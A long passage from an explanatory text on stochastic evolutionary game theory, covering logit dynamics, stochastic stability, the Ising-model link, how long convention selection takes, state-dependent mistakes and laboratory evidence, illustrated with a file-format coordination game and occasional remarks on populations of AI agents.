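At β = 1, the weights are e⁹ ≈ 8,103 for all playing 2, 3e³ ≈ 60 and 3e² ≈ 22 for the mixed states, and e⁶ ≈ 403 for all playing 1. They add up to about 8,589, so all playing 2 has 94% of the total weight.

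The share of convention 1 first rises and then falls as the noise decreases. At first, mixed states become rare, which raises the shares of both conventions. As the noise decreases further, the share of convention 2 keeps rising while that of convention 1 falls. Blume describes the same two stages in the model with equally likely mistakes and calls them equilibrium emergence and equilibrium selection. An analysis of vanishing noise covers only the end of the second stage.

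Under the logit rule, the resistance of a mistake is the payoff the agent gives up by making it. On the triangle, the first agent to leave convention 1 gets 4 instead of 8, so it gives up 4. Either of the others can then switch to convention 2 without a mistake, so the resistance of convention 1 is 4. Leaving convention 2 takes two mistakes, with resistances of 6 and 1, for a total of 7. The resistances of the two conventions differ by 3, as do their potentials, 9 and 6. When all mistakes were equally likely, the resistance was one for convention 1 and two for convention 2.

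The two rules no longer agree when a fourth agent is added and each agent plays with the other three. An agent playing 2 switches to 1 if two of its three partners play 1, because two thirds is above the 60% threshold. An agent playing 1 switches to 2 if two of its partners play 2. It therefore takes two mistakes to leave either convention. If all mistakes are equally likely, the population spends exactly the same share of time in each convention, and both are stochastically stable. The logit rule still selects convention 2, because its potential is 6 × 3 = 18, compared with 6 × 2 = 12 for convention 1. At β = 1, the population spends e⁶, or about 400, times as long in convention 2 as in convention 1.

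Blume gives examples of small networks with the same property and attributes it to rounding. An agent with three partners cannot have exactly 60% of them playing 1, so a count of mistakes does not reflect how close the threshold is to one half, but choice probabilities under the logit rule depend on it through the payoffs. Blume did not know how special these networks are, but adding links to them can extend the effect to arbitrarily large populations.

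### Large populations and other networks

In a large population where everyone meets everyone, rounding hardly matters, and the two rules differ in how much they favour convention 2. If each agent responds to its average payoff and a share p of the others play 1, the payoff from action 1 is 5p − 3 higher than the payoff from action 2. Leaving convention 1 requires 40% of the N agents to make mistakes. The payoff lost per mistake falls from about 2 to almost nothing and averages 1, so the total loss is 0.4N. Leaving convention 2 requires 60% of the agents to make mistakes. The loss per mistake falls from about 3 to almost nothing and averages 1.5, for a total of 0.9N.

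| | To leave convention 1 | To leave convention 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely mistakes (number of mistakes) | 0.4N | 0.6N |
| Logit rule (payoff given up) | 0.4N | 0.9N |

The two rows have different units, so only the ratio within each row matters. Convention 2 is 1.5 times as hard to leave as convention 1 if all mistakes are equally likely, and 2.25 times as hard under the logit rule. Leaving convention 2 takes more mistakes, and agents lose more payoff per mistake on average.

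In a large mixed population with two actions, both rules must give the same ranking of the conventions. The payoff difference is linear in p, so the total payoff lost in leaving a convention is the area of a triangle. The triangle's base is the share of agents who must err, and its height is the payoff lost by the first mistake. The slope is the same for both conventions, so the triangle with the longer base is also taller and has the larger area.

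Blume concludes that under the logit rule, the same convention is selected whatever the shape of the network, provided agents add up their payoffs. If a pair's potential is highest when both agents play 2, then the total potential of any network is highest when everyone plays 2. A developer who knew that a group of agents followed the logit rule could therefore predict which convention prevails as the noise vanishes without knowing who talks to whom.

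### The link with magnets

The title of Blume's 1993 paper refers to statistical mechanics because physicists already used this formula for magnets. In the Ising model of a magnet, each atom on a grid has a spin that points up or down. J is the strength with which neighbouring spins tend to align, and h is an outside magnetic field that pulls all spins in one direction. Heat disturbs the spins at random, and β is the inverse of the temperature. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010) notes that logit revision in a potential game is the same Markov chain as Glauber dynamics, a standard way to simulate such systems by updating one spin at a time. Physicists usually give the potential the opposite sign and call it energy, so their systems tend towards its minimum.

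In the spin version of the file-format game, up stands for action 1 and down for action 2. The coupling J is a quarter of the sum of the two losses from deviating, (2 + 3)/4 = 5/4. The field is a quarter of their difference for each partner, (2 − 3)/4 = −1/4. The coupling measures how much it matters to match, and the field measures the pull towards one action whatever the others do. Here the field is negative and pulls towards action 2, which means that convention 2 is risk-dominant. The lecture *Thermodynamical behaviour in evolutionary games* gives this translation for all symmetric games with two actions. In its terms, a coordination game is a ferromagnet, a material in which spins align. A game in which players want to differ is an antiferromagnet, whose spins form a chequerboard on a square grid.

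The translation allows economists to use known results about magnets at noise levels that are not close to zero. When everyone meets everyone and the population is large, it spends most of its time near shares p that solve

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(5p − 3))).

The right-hand side is the probability that an agent chooses 1 when a share p of the others play it, so at a solution this probability equals p. Blume and Durlauf write the same equation as m = tanh β(h + Jm), where m is the share playing 1 minus the share playing 2. Physicists call it the Curie-Weiss equation. Researchers have since fitted curves of this kind to groups of language-model agents.

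At β = 1 the only solution is p ≈ 6%. Convention 1 is a Nash equilibrium, but at this noise level a large population that starts with everyone playing 1 will soon drift to a state where nearly everyone plays 2, without any unusual run of mistakes. Above β ≈ 1.4 there are three solutions, which at β = 2 are about 0.25%, 67% and 98%. The middle one is unstable, and the population can stay near either of the others for a long time. The Gibbs formula determines which of those two the population spends more time near in the long run.

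Trees of mistakes identify only the state that is selected as noise vanishes. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) relies on the exact formula behind them for games without a potential, but that formula quickly becomes unwieldy. The triangle has eight states if we track which agent plays which action, and 384 trees lead to each state. When a game has a potential, each state needs only one exponential. Comparing two states does not require Z, the sum of these exponentials over all 2ᴺ states for N agents with two actions each.

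When two names are equally good, the field is zero. If the payoff is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, the coupling is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, and Blume and Durlauf's conditions imply that a large mixed population forms a majority only when β is above 2. Below 2, agents respond too weakly to one another's choices, and each name keeps about half the users. Above 2, one name has the majority at any given time, and by symmetry each name has it for half of an unlimited run. The formula gives these shares exactly, but it doesn't give how long the population takes to switch from one name to the other.

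## How long selection takes, 1993 to 2013

A population that starts in convention 1 must leave it before the long-run prediction can come true. The time this takes is easy to compute in the simplest version of the model by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, in which everyone revises at once. Convention 1 breaks up when more than 40% of the agents err in the same period. For 10 agents this means at least five errors, which happens about once in 16,000 periods if each agent errs with probability 5%.

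| Agents | Average wait to leave convention 1 | Average wait to leave convention 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,000 periods | 12 million periods |
| 20 | 5 million periods | 1.5 trillion periods |
| 100 | 2 × 10²⁶ periods | 2 × 10⁵² periods |

Ten agents that each chose once a second would get through 16,000 periods in under five hours, but a hundred agents would need hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe to leave convention 1. Rarer mistakes make the long-run prediction sharper but lengthen the time before it applies. If the 10 agents err 1% of the time instead of 5%, they take 41 million periods to leave convention 1.

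Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, estimate that selection takes roughly ε⁻ᴺ for N agents who err with probability ε. They note that Kandori and colleagues had recognized how long this is in large populations and recommended their model for small ones. The survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) repeats an example from Kandori and colleagues' 1993 paper. The QWERTY keyboard is widely thought to be inefficient, but it has so many users that independent mistakes will not replace it in any reasonable time.

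### What happens before the long run

Under the logit rule, how long selection takes depends on β and the potential. In *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012) studied the mixing time, the number of revisions needed to bring the probability of every event within 1/4 of its long-run value from any starting state. They proved that in potential games the mixing time is at most exponential in β and in the largest difference in potential, and that some potential games do take that long. If every player has an action that is best whatever the others do, the mixing time stays below a limit that does not depend on β. Long waits at high β occur because the process can get stuck at one of several equilibria.

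With two agents in the file-format game, the mixing time grows in proportion to 1 + exp(2β). The 2 in the exponent is the payoff an agent loses by switching away from convention 1 while the other agent keeps it. The expression is about 8 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 5 and 485 million at β = 10.

Until then, the long-run shares describe the population poorly. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011) looked for a better description in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*. They call a probability distribution metastable if a process that starts from it stays close to it for a long time. One such distribution puts probability 1 on convention 1. If two agents start in that convention at β = 10, the probability that they are not in it stays at or below 1% for nearly 5 million revisions.

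For larger groups, they studied a population in which everyone plays with everyone and two actions are equally good. Each match adds 1 to an agent's payoff and each mismatch subtracts 1. If β is high enough and one action has a clear lead, the population almost certainly agrees on that action within n⁴ revisions, where n is the number of agents. It then stays with that action for longer than any fixed power of n. In a population of 100, a lead of 58 to 42 is enough at the lowest β the theorem covers. According to the long-run formula, the population spends half its time on each action, but an observer would see only the one that took the early lead.

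A population can also get stuck without any convention. If agents earn something only when all of them choose the same action, then as long as at least two deviate from the rest, nobody can gain or lose by changing alone, so everyone chooses at random. Auletta and colleagues showed that this can last for a time that grows like 2ⁿ, where n is the number of agents.

### Neighbours on a ring

Ellison (1993) argued in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that how long selection takes depends on who meets whom. History determines a large population's convention if everyone meets everyone, but if agents meet only a few neighbours, rare mistakes can quickly move the population to the risk-dominant convention.

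Suppose agents sit in a ring, and each plays the file-format game with the agent on its left and the agent on its right. As in the group of three, an agent with one partner on each format chooses format 2. A single mistake can then spread:

1. Everyone plays 1, and one agent switches to 2 by mistake: 1 1 1 2 1 1 1 1.
2. One of its neighbours revises next. It now has one partner on each format, so it switches: 1 1 1 2 2 1 1 1.
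3. Each of these two agents has a partner who plays 2, so both keep format 2 when they revise. The agents on either side of them switch: 1 1 2 2 2 2 1 1.
4. The cluster goes on growing at both ends until everyone plays 2.

The mistake does not spread if the agent who made it revises before either neighbour does, which happens one time in three. A single agent using format 1 in a ring of agents using format 2 never spreads format 1, because its neighbours also have one partner on each format and keep format 2.

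The clusters grow in parallel all around the ring, so a larger population takes no longer. A rough calculation with a 5% mistake rate suggests that about nine in ten agents play 2 after each has revised about ten times, whether the ring has a hundred members or a million.

Weidenholzer gives the general result for agents who play with k neighbours on each side. Starting the spread of the risk-dominant action takes at most k adjacent mistakes, and undoing it takes at least one mistake for every k + 1 agents. As mistakes become rare, the wait is therefore of order ε⁻ᵏ. In the file-format game with 100 agents, the exponent is 1 when each agent plays with its two nearest neighbours and 40 when everyone meets everyone.

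Experiments with people provide some evidence for this. Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998), in *Coordination and local interaction*, had people repeatedly play a three-player coordination game. Those in fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant convention, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. A follow-up experiment, *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, also found less payoff-dominant play around a circle. Neighbourhood size made no difference there in the long run, which fits the theory's prediction that it affects only the speed. But the fixed groups reached their convention without a long wait for mistakes, so the early rounds seem to have mattered more for them than the long run that the theory describes.

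The ring does not select between two equally good names, because neither has an advantage where their users meet, and the border between them moves at random. Auletta and colleagues found that each name then wins with a probability close to its initial share of the agents. If one name is risk-dominant, a handful of initial users can be enough to make it almost certain to win.

### Evolution in small steps

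Mistakes can also change a convention faster if they do not all have to happen at once. Ellison's *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (2000) built a general test on this idea. The radius of a convention is the smallest number of mistakes that takes the population out of the convention's basin of attraction. The coradius is the smallest number of mistakes needed to reach the convention from the starting point that requires the most. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is stochastically stable, and the wait to reach it is at most of order ε^(−coradius). For convention 2 in a mixed population of 100 agents, the radius is 60 and the coradius is 40.

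This simple test fails for the game with a third format. Convention 1 is selected there, but its radius is only 40% of the population, while its coradius is 50%, the total for the route from convention 2 through convention 3. Ellison's modified coradius subtracts the radius of every stable state where the population can stop on the way. The radius of convention 3 is 25%, so the modified coradius of convention 1 is 50% − 25% = 25%. This is less than its radius of 40%, which proves that convention 1 is selected.

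The subtraction also gives the right waiting time. In a population of 100, the agents need about 25 simultaneous mistakes to reach convention 3, and they can stay there until another 25 occur together. Waiting for two events in turn, each with probability of order ε²⁵, takes far less time than waiting for a single event with probability of order ε⁵⁰. Weidenholzer repeats Ellison's analogy that a mouse would evolve into a bat much faster if the intermediate form, a mouse with a flap of skin, could survive.

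### Which networks are fast

The wait depends on the network, and a ring is an extreme case. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, worked out this dependence for the logit rule with little noise. They imagine the agents switching to the risk-dominant action one by one. At each stage, they count the links between agents who have switched and agents who have not, then subtract a bias for every agent who has. The barrier is the highest value this reaches when the agents switch in the order that keeps that peak as low as possible. The wait to reach the convention grows as exp(2βΓ), where Γ is the height of the barrier in the part of the network where it is highest.

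On a square grid, an agent with four partners prefers format 2 if at least two of them play it. A rectangular block of agents playing 2 therefore persists but cannot grow without a mistake, since each agent just outside its sides has only one partner in the block. If one of these outside agents switches by mistake, the agents next to it along the side then have two partners playing 2, so they switch too. The switching spreads along the side until the block has gained a whole row. Once a block reaches a certain size, which does not depend on the size of the grid, it tends to grow faster than mistakes shrink it.

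| Network | How the barrier grows with the number of agents n |
|---|---|
| Links only between agents who are near one another in space | stays bounded |
| Grid with added long links, mostly short | at least as fast as log n / log log n |
| Grid with added long links, many of them far-reaching | in proportion to n |
| Random network in which everyone has k partners | in proportion to n |

The last two rows hold only if the advantage of the risk-dominant action is not too large. For random networks, the bias per agent must be below k − 2. The bias is k/5 in the file-format game, so the wait is exponential in n once every agent has three random partners. Diseases, by contrast, spread fastest through well-connected networks, because one contact is enough for an infection. An agent changes its format only when enough of its partners have already changed theirs.

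Even the fast networks are fast only in a limited sense, because Montanari and Saberi let the noise go to zero. Kreindler and Young (2011) point out in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* that the wait for even a single agent to deviate then becomes extremely long.

### Fast selection with more noise

Kreindler and Young asked whether the noise has to be so small. For large populations in which everyone meets everyone and agents follow the logit rule, they found a critical noise level below which the wait grows exponentially with the number of agents and above which it stays bounded however many there are.

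In the file-format game, the critical level is β ≈ 1.4, where the equation for the population's resting points goes from one solution to three as β rises. At that level, an agent surrounded by others playing format 1 chooses format 2 by mistake about 6% of the time. At β = 1, a large population drifts out of convention 1 by itself, and 80% play format 2 after only about eight revisions per agent.

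The critical noise level also depends on the payoff from the risk-dominant action. If two players who both chose format 2 got 4 each instead of 3, an initial error rate of about 4% would be enough for fast selection. Kreindler and Young report that when the initial error rate is about 5% and the payoffs allow fast selection, the wait is roughly 20 to 50 periods, similar to the waits on local networks.

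These short waits depend on the logit rule. If agents made mistakes at the same rate regardless of what the others did, a large population in convention 1 with a 6% error rate would stay near 94% format 1, and it would leave quickly only if the error rate were above 40%. Under the logit rule, each deviation reduces the payoff an agent loses by deviating next, which makes another deviation more likely. Two populations with the same error rate near convention 1 can therefore have very different waiting times. To predict the wait, a developer would have to measure how often agents deviate when the others are divided as well as when they agree.

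Agents who see only a few others can also change conventions quickly. Kreindler and Young describe a 2001 result by Sandholm for agents who respond to small random samples. If each agent looks at two others, it chooses format 2 if either plays it. When 5% of a large population plays format 2, 9.75% of these samples include at least one of them, so the share tends to rise until nearly everyone plays format 2. The samples must be drawn at random from the whole population, and someone must play format 2 at the start.

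### Which limit comes first

The predictions so far come from taking limits, in which the noise goes to zero, the population becomes infinite, or time runs on forever. The result can depend on the order in which these limits are taken. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) examines whether the long-run shares depend on which limit is taken first, the one in noise or the one in population size.

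Taking the noise to zero first means making mistakes ever rarer with the number of agents fixed, while taking the population to infinity first means adding ever more agents with the noise fixed. Sandholm proved that in two-action games where agents choose the better reply with some noise, both orders give the same result, as does changing both quantities together. In the file-format game, the long-run share of convention 1 shrinks roughly as exp(−βN/2) in every case under the logit rule, and roughly as ε^(N/5) with equally likely mistakes.

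When agents imitate one another, the result can depend on whether the limit of rare random changes or the limit of a large population is taken first. Suppose drivers gain by taking the less crowded of two roads, and they copy other drivers who did well, apart from rare random changes. Once everybody takes the same road, there is nobody on the other road to copy. If the number of drivers is fixed and random changes become ever rarer, the drivers spend nearly all their time together on one road. If the rate of random changes is fixed and the number of drivers grows, there is always somebody on the other road to copy, and traffic stays near the balance at which both roads are equally good. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson found this kind of difference in the 1990s and argued that economic applications should usually take the large-population limit first.

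Sandholm's theorem covers only long-run shares, and a population may still take a very long time to reach them. At β = 2, a population of fixed size will, given unlimited time, spend most of it with nearly everyone on format 2. But over any fixed period, a large enough population that starts in convention 1 stays near 98% format 1. The second case is usually the better description of a group of agents that runs for a month.

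### Populations that grow

Sandholm and Pauzner let time and population increase together. Their agents follow the same rule as in the calculation with 10 and 100 agents, and newcomers choose the better reply to what the population is doing. What happens depends on how fast the population grows compared with ln t, the natural logarithm of the number of periods so far. For the file-format game with 5% mistakes, their formulas give these limits:

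| Number of agents in period t | What the population does |
|---|---|
| grows without bound, but slower than 0.87 ln t | switches conventions forever, but is ever more likely to be in convention 2 |
| grows faster than 0.87 ln t but slower than 1.80 ln t | eventually stays in convention 2 for good |
| grows faster than 1.80 ln t | eventually stays in one convention for good, and it can be either |

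The figure of 1.80 comes from the probability that more than 40% of N agents err at once, which falls roughly as exp(−N/1.80). If N is 1.80 ln t, this probability is 1/t. The sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without bound, so an escape from convention 1 eventually comes. If N grows twice as fast, the probability is 1/t². These probabilities add up to only about 1.6, so escapes eventually stop. The limit of 0.87 follows in the same way from the 60% of agents who must err to leave convention 2.

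Logarithmic growth is slow. A population on the upper limit has about 25 agents after a million periods and 37 after a billion. Almost any population that keeps growing grows faster than that. Sandholm and Pauzner also proved that if growth is at least logarithmic, the probability that the population never leaves its starting convention approaches 1 as mistakes become rare. The starting convention also determines the outcome in a population of fixed size, unless the period of interest is more than exponentially long compared with the number of agents.

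This matters for AI agents because new copies of a program can be started quickly, so the population can grow very fast. If the agents respond to what is popular overall and rarely err, the first few dozen may fix a convention for the thousands that follow, even if rare mistakes would eventually select a different one. Researchers have since computed how long that selection would take in groups of language-model agents.

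Growth need not protect the first convention if agents respond only to a few neighbours. Sandholm and Pauzner thought rare mistakes would probably still select the risk-dominant convention then, because the number of mistakes needed to start its spread stays the same as the population grows. Their result also assumes that newcomers mostly adopt the convention they find. If 67 agents that all play format 2 join 100 agents that play format 1, the newcomers make up just over 40% of the population, which is enough to make the older agents switch to format 2. A developer could therefore overturn a convention in one step by releasing many copies of a new model with a different default.

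## The form of the noise changes the winner, 1996 to 2018

Equally likely mistakes and the logit rule both select convention 2 in the file-format game, but some equally simple noise rules select convention 1. Agents in convention 1 already earn 4, the highest payoff in the game, so they have little reason to experiment. Agents in convention 2 might deviate more often in the hope of reaching convention 1. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, raised this possibility as an objection to the 1993 models. They proved that if mistake rates can vary between states without restriction, rare mistakes can select any convention.

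### Any convention can win

Suppose each of 100 agents meets everyone, and they revise their actions one at a time. An agent errs with probability ε when action 2 is better and ε² when action 1 is better. Leaving convention 2 takes 60 mistakes, which have a combined probability of order ε⁶⁰. Leaving convention 1 takes 40 mistakes, with a combined probability of order ε⁸⁰. Convention 1 is therefore harder to leave, so it wins. If ε is 10%, the population spends about 4 × 10²² times as long in convention 1 as in convention 2. If the mistake rate is 10% whichever action is better, the population instead spends about 10¹⁹ times as long in convention 2 as in convention 1.

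If the mistake rate is εᵃ when action 1 is better, the resistances are 40a for leaving convention 1 and 60 for leaving convention 2, so convention 1 wins when a is greater than 3/2. Bergin and Lipman's example is this game with all payoffs doubled, and they find the same limit for large populations. When a is exactly 3/2, multiplying the mistake rate by a constant can produce any split of the population's time between the two conventions. For example, with a rate of 0.973 × ε^1.5, the share of time spent in convention 1 approaches three quarters as ε goes to zero.

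Bergin and Lipman's theorem covers any process with a finite number of states. For any stationary distribution of the process without mistakes, some sequence of mistake rates, all shrinking to zero, makes the long-run shares of time approach that distribution. These stationary distributions can divide the time between the conventions in any proportion.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two conventions:

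1. Fix a small total and divide it between the mistake rates in the two conventions.
2. If the rate in convention 1 is zero, the population never leaves convention 1 once it is there, so in the long run it spends all its time there. The same holds for convention 2.
3. As the division moves gradually from one extreme to the other, the long-run share of convention 1 changes continuously from 100% to 0%. It therefore takes every value in between, however small the total is.

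Bergin and Lipman considered some patterns of mistakes implausible, and argued that theorists need a model of why agents err before they can assume anything about the rates. Mistakes might be experiments, which people probably make less often when they are well paid or experienced, or errors of calculation, which are probably more common in complicated situations.

Unequal rates also mean that the route with the fewest mistakes may not be the most likely one. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, finds the most likely route with Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path through a network. The length of each move is minus the logarithm of its probability, so the shortest path is the most likely route.

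### Mistakes that take effort to avoid

Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, supplied a model of why agents err. Their agents can make mistakes rarer by taking more care, but care takes effort. An agent chooses its mistake probability ε to maximize its payoff minus δv(ε), where v(ε) measures the effort and δ is the weight the agent gives to it. The effort grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so nobody avoids mistakes completely. The best choice satisfies

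−v′(ε) = L/δ,

where L is the payoff the agent expects to lose if it slips. The left side is the extra effort needed to reduce ε a little further.

One example in the paper is v(ε) = ε − ln ε, which gives ε = δ/(δ + L). Suppose that an agent who slips chooses its format by tossing a coin. Its average loss L is then 1 in convention 1 and 1.5 in convention 2, half the loss from using the wrong format. If δ is 0.01, agents slip 0.99% of the time in convention 1 and 0.66% of the time in convention 2. As δ shrinks, both rates go to zero, but their ratio approaches 1.5. Because the ratio approaches a constant, the number of mistakes still determines the winner, and convention 2 wins.

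In symmetric games with two actions, van Damme and Weibull's result needs no further conditions. As under the logit rule, leaving the risk-dominant convention takes more mistakes than leaving the other one, and mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer.

Van Damme and Weibull need further conditions when the players have different roles. Suppose that two players get 5 and 1 if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they mismatch. A is risk-dominant because the product of the players' losses from deviating is larger under A (5 × 1) than under B (2 × 2). But the player who gets 1 under A loses only 1 by deviating, while every other deviation from a convention loses at least 2. If mistakes that lose 1 are vastly more common than the rest, only those mistakes matter. They break up A, so B can win. Van Damme and Weibull had to construct an artificial effort function to produce this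 failure. They recover Young's results by requiring the rates of all mistakes that reduce a player's payoff to stay within a constant factor of one another.

Ivar Kolstad argues that the result follows from the assumption that agents look at payoff losses when they choose how often to err, not from the effort that care takes. This matters in the file-format game because agents in convention 1 earn more than those in convention 2 (4 against 3) but lose less from a mistake (2 against 3). Convention 2 has the advantage if agents are more careful when they have more to lose, and convention 1 has it if agents experiment less when they earn more.

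The benefit to convention 1 may still be too small to change the winner. Suppose that the mistake rate is exp(−β × the payoff of the better action) in a large population of N agents. For the population to leave convention 1, 40% of the agents must err. The payoff of the better action falls from 4 to 2.4 as they do, averaging 3.2, so the total over these agents is 1.28N. To leave convention 2, 60% must err while the payoff falls from 3 to 2.4, averaging 2.7, for a total of 1.62N. Convention 2 still wins because its total is larger. But if every agent receives 10 extra whenever its partner uses format 1, the totals become 4.48N and 3.42N, and convention 1 wins. The logit rule still selects convention 2 because this bonus does not change the potential.

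### The symmetry that risk dominance needs

Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, asked which noise rules select the risk-dominant convention. Let Δ be the payoff of action 1 minus that of action 2. Blume writes the odds of choosing action 1 as exp(β g(Δ)), where g(0) = 0 and g never decreases as Δ grows. For the logit rule, g(Δ) = Δ. When all mistakes are equally likely, g(Δ) is 1 if Δ is positive and −1 if it is negative.

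The condition is g(−Δ) = −g(Δ), which Blume calls skew-symmetry, so a payoff advantage of a given size has the same effect whichever action has it. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, the sign of the integral of g over the possible values of Δ determines the winner. In the file-format game, Δ runs from −3, when everyone plays 2, to 2, when everyone plays 1. Under any skew-symmetric rule, the part of the integral from −2 to 0 cancels the part from 0 to 2, leaving the part from −3 to −2. Since g is negative there, convention 2 wins.

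The rule with mistake rates ε and ε² corresponds to g = −1 for negative Δ and, for small ε, g = 2 for positive Δ. The integral is then −3 + 4 = 1, so the rule selects convention 1. Blume proved that every rule without the symmetry fails to select the risk-dominant convention in at least one coordination game.

A fixed preference for one action breaks the symmetry, but the payoffs outweigh it once the noise is low enough. Suppose agents follow the logit rule, except that a liking for format 1 adds h to the log odds of choosing it. The population then favours convention 1 as long as h is greater than β/2, a threshold that rises as the noise falls. At β = 2, the condition holds if an agent facing equal payoffs chooses format 1 more than 73% of the time.

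Blume showed that the risk-dominant convention still wins when each agent has its own skew-symmetric rule and noise level, provided that every agent's noise vanishes. A population that combines two language models could therefore still settle into the risk-dominant convention, even if there is no closed formula for its long-run shares.

Two skew-symmetric noise rules can select different conventions when payoffs do not change in proportion to the number of users. Suppose that joining a network pays 7p² − 2 when a share p of the population has joined, and staying out pays nothing. Joining is better only when p exceeds 53%, so equally likely mistakes select the convention in which everyone stays out. The logit rule selects the convention in which everyone joins, because the average of 7p² − 2 over all values of p is positive, at 1/3. Under this rule, agents are less likely to make mistakes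 that lose them more, and the first agent to leave a full network loses 5, while the first to join an empty one loses only 2.

### Mistakes among neighbours

Bergin and Lipman keep the population size fixed while mistakes become rare. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi proved in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations* that if agents interact only locally, then for any given pattern of mistake rates, the risk-dominant convention wins once the population is large enough.

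On a ring of N agents where each plays with two neighbours, one mistake can overturn convention 1, while overturning convention 2 takes mistakes by at least half the agents. If mistakes have probability εᵃ in convention 1 and ε elsewhere, the resistance to leaving convention 1 is a and the resistance to leaving convention 2 is at least N/2. Convention 2 therefore wins in any ring of more than 2a agents. With a = 2, as in the reversal, five agents are enough. When every agent plays with every other, a larger population does not help convention 2, because both resistances grow in proportion to N.

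### Deviating on purpose

Some deviations are attempts to change the convention, such as a strike or a refusal to accept the usual terms. In *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play* (2010), Naidu, Hwang and Bowles studied agents who deviate only towards conventions that would give them a higher payoff. In the file-format game, everyone prefers convention 1, so such agents would never leave it, and the population would settle into it.

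The effect is less obvious when two groups want different things. Naidu and colleagues give an example with three contracts, which we can imagine as agreements between tenants and landowners. The two groups are the same size, and a pair that cannot agree gets nothing.

| Contract | Tenant gets | Landowner gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60 |
| B | 12 | 20 |
| C | 36 | 1 |

If all mistakes are equally likely, contract B wins. As with Young's marriage norms, a lopsided contract is easy to dislodge. Under C, landowners do better to propose B once more than one tenant in 21 proposes it by mistake. The tenants' mistakes thus cause a change that makes the tenants worse off. In general, when all mistakes are equally likely in these games, the group that loses from a change causes it by mistake.

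If agents deviate only on purpose, tenants have to hold out for a better contract until the landowners give in. Moving from A to B takes deviations by 75% of the tenants, and moving from B to A takes 71% of the landowners. The tree with the lowest total now leads to contract A. Deliberate deviations select the contract with the highest product of the two groups' payoffs (5 × 60 = 300), whereas equally likely mistakes selected the one that gives each group the same fraction of its best possible payoff, here one third.

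A smaller group has an advantage when deviations are deliberate, because a large share of its members is more likely to deviate at the same time by chance. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, use this to explain how an unequal convention such as segregated bus seating in the American South could last. If the poor greatly outnumber the rich and their deviations are mostly deliberate, the unequal convention can be stochastically stable even when the equal one is risk-dominant and has a higher total payoff.

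### Switching together

*Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton, 2008) also allows groups of players to switch actions together when none of them loses by it. If such joint switches are far more common than mistakes, then in two-player, two-action games, a convention that is better for both players wins. If neither convention is better for both, the risk-dominant one wins.

Newton also worked out how common joint switches must be to change the winner. Let a single mistake have probability ε and a joint switch have probability ε^λ. In the file-format game, leaving convention 1 takes mistakes in 40% of the plays an agent samples, a resistance of 0.4 per play sampled. Leaving convention 2 takes joint switches in 60% of them, a resistance of 0.6λ per play sampled. Convention 1 therefore wins if λ is below 2/3. If agents make a mistake once in a thousand plays, joint switches must occur more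 often than about once in a hundred.

Joint switches could also shorten the wait, because players who gain by switching together have reason to do so again, while a player who loses payoff through a mistake has reason not to repeat it. Newton expects this to matter most in small populations whose members communicate well. Such populations could include AI agents that exchange messages before choosing a format.

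### How people err

Three laboratory experiments tested these rules on people. In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) had people play coordination games on a network. They found that 96% of decisions were best replies to the current situation, and that people deviated from the best reply less often when doing so would lose them more payoff. This supports payoff-dependent rules, such as the logit rule, over rules that make all mistakes equally likely. There was little sign that deviations clustered in time or on the network, though some people deviated more than others.

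*An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) studied a large population of two groups that preferred different conventions. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles report that subjects deviated from their best reply 2.25% of the time when it was their preferred action and 20.85% of the time when it was the other action. The deviation rate depended on the payoff from the best reply but not on the payoff from the deviation. This counts against the logit rule, under which only the difference between the two payoffs matters, and fits a rule in which people deviate more when they are doing badly. Subjects also deviated less over time.

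With only two actions, it is hard to tell whether people deviate because they earn little or because they want to change the convention. Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (2018), therefore gave subjects five actions. One hundred students in Hong Kong took part in five sessions of 200 periods. In each session, members of one group of ten played with members of another. Subjects knew their own payoff from agreeing on each action, but not the other group's payoffs, and they saw what the other group had done in the last period.

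More than 90% of choices in every session were best replies. Of the 1,012 deviations, 844 were to actions that would have paid the subject more than the best reply if both sides had agreed on them. When a particular action was the best reply, one group deviated 2% of the time and the other 11%. In the group that deviated more, 97% of deviations were toward a higher payoff, compared with the 75% expected if all deviations were equally likely. People also deviated more when their best reply had a low expected payoff. The experiment supports a rule for deviations that is payoff-dependent and deliberate.

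Hwang, Lim and colleagues also worked out which division of payoffs each kind of rule selects when there are many possible contracts:

| | Agents may ask for more or less | Agents deviate only to ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely deviations | each side gets the same fraction of its best possible payoff | the product of the payoffs is highest |
| Logit rule | a new solution, in which a better best possible payoff can hurt a side | both sides get the same payoff |

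Their measurements point to the bottom right cell. When contracts differ only slightly, about half of a group must deviate to overturn any of them, so the payoff lost in each deviation determines which contract lasts longest. The side with the lower payoff loses least by deviating, and an equal contract makes that lower payoff as high as possible.

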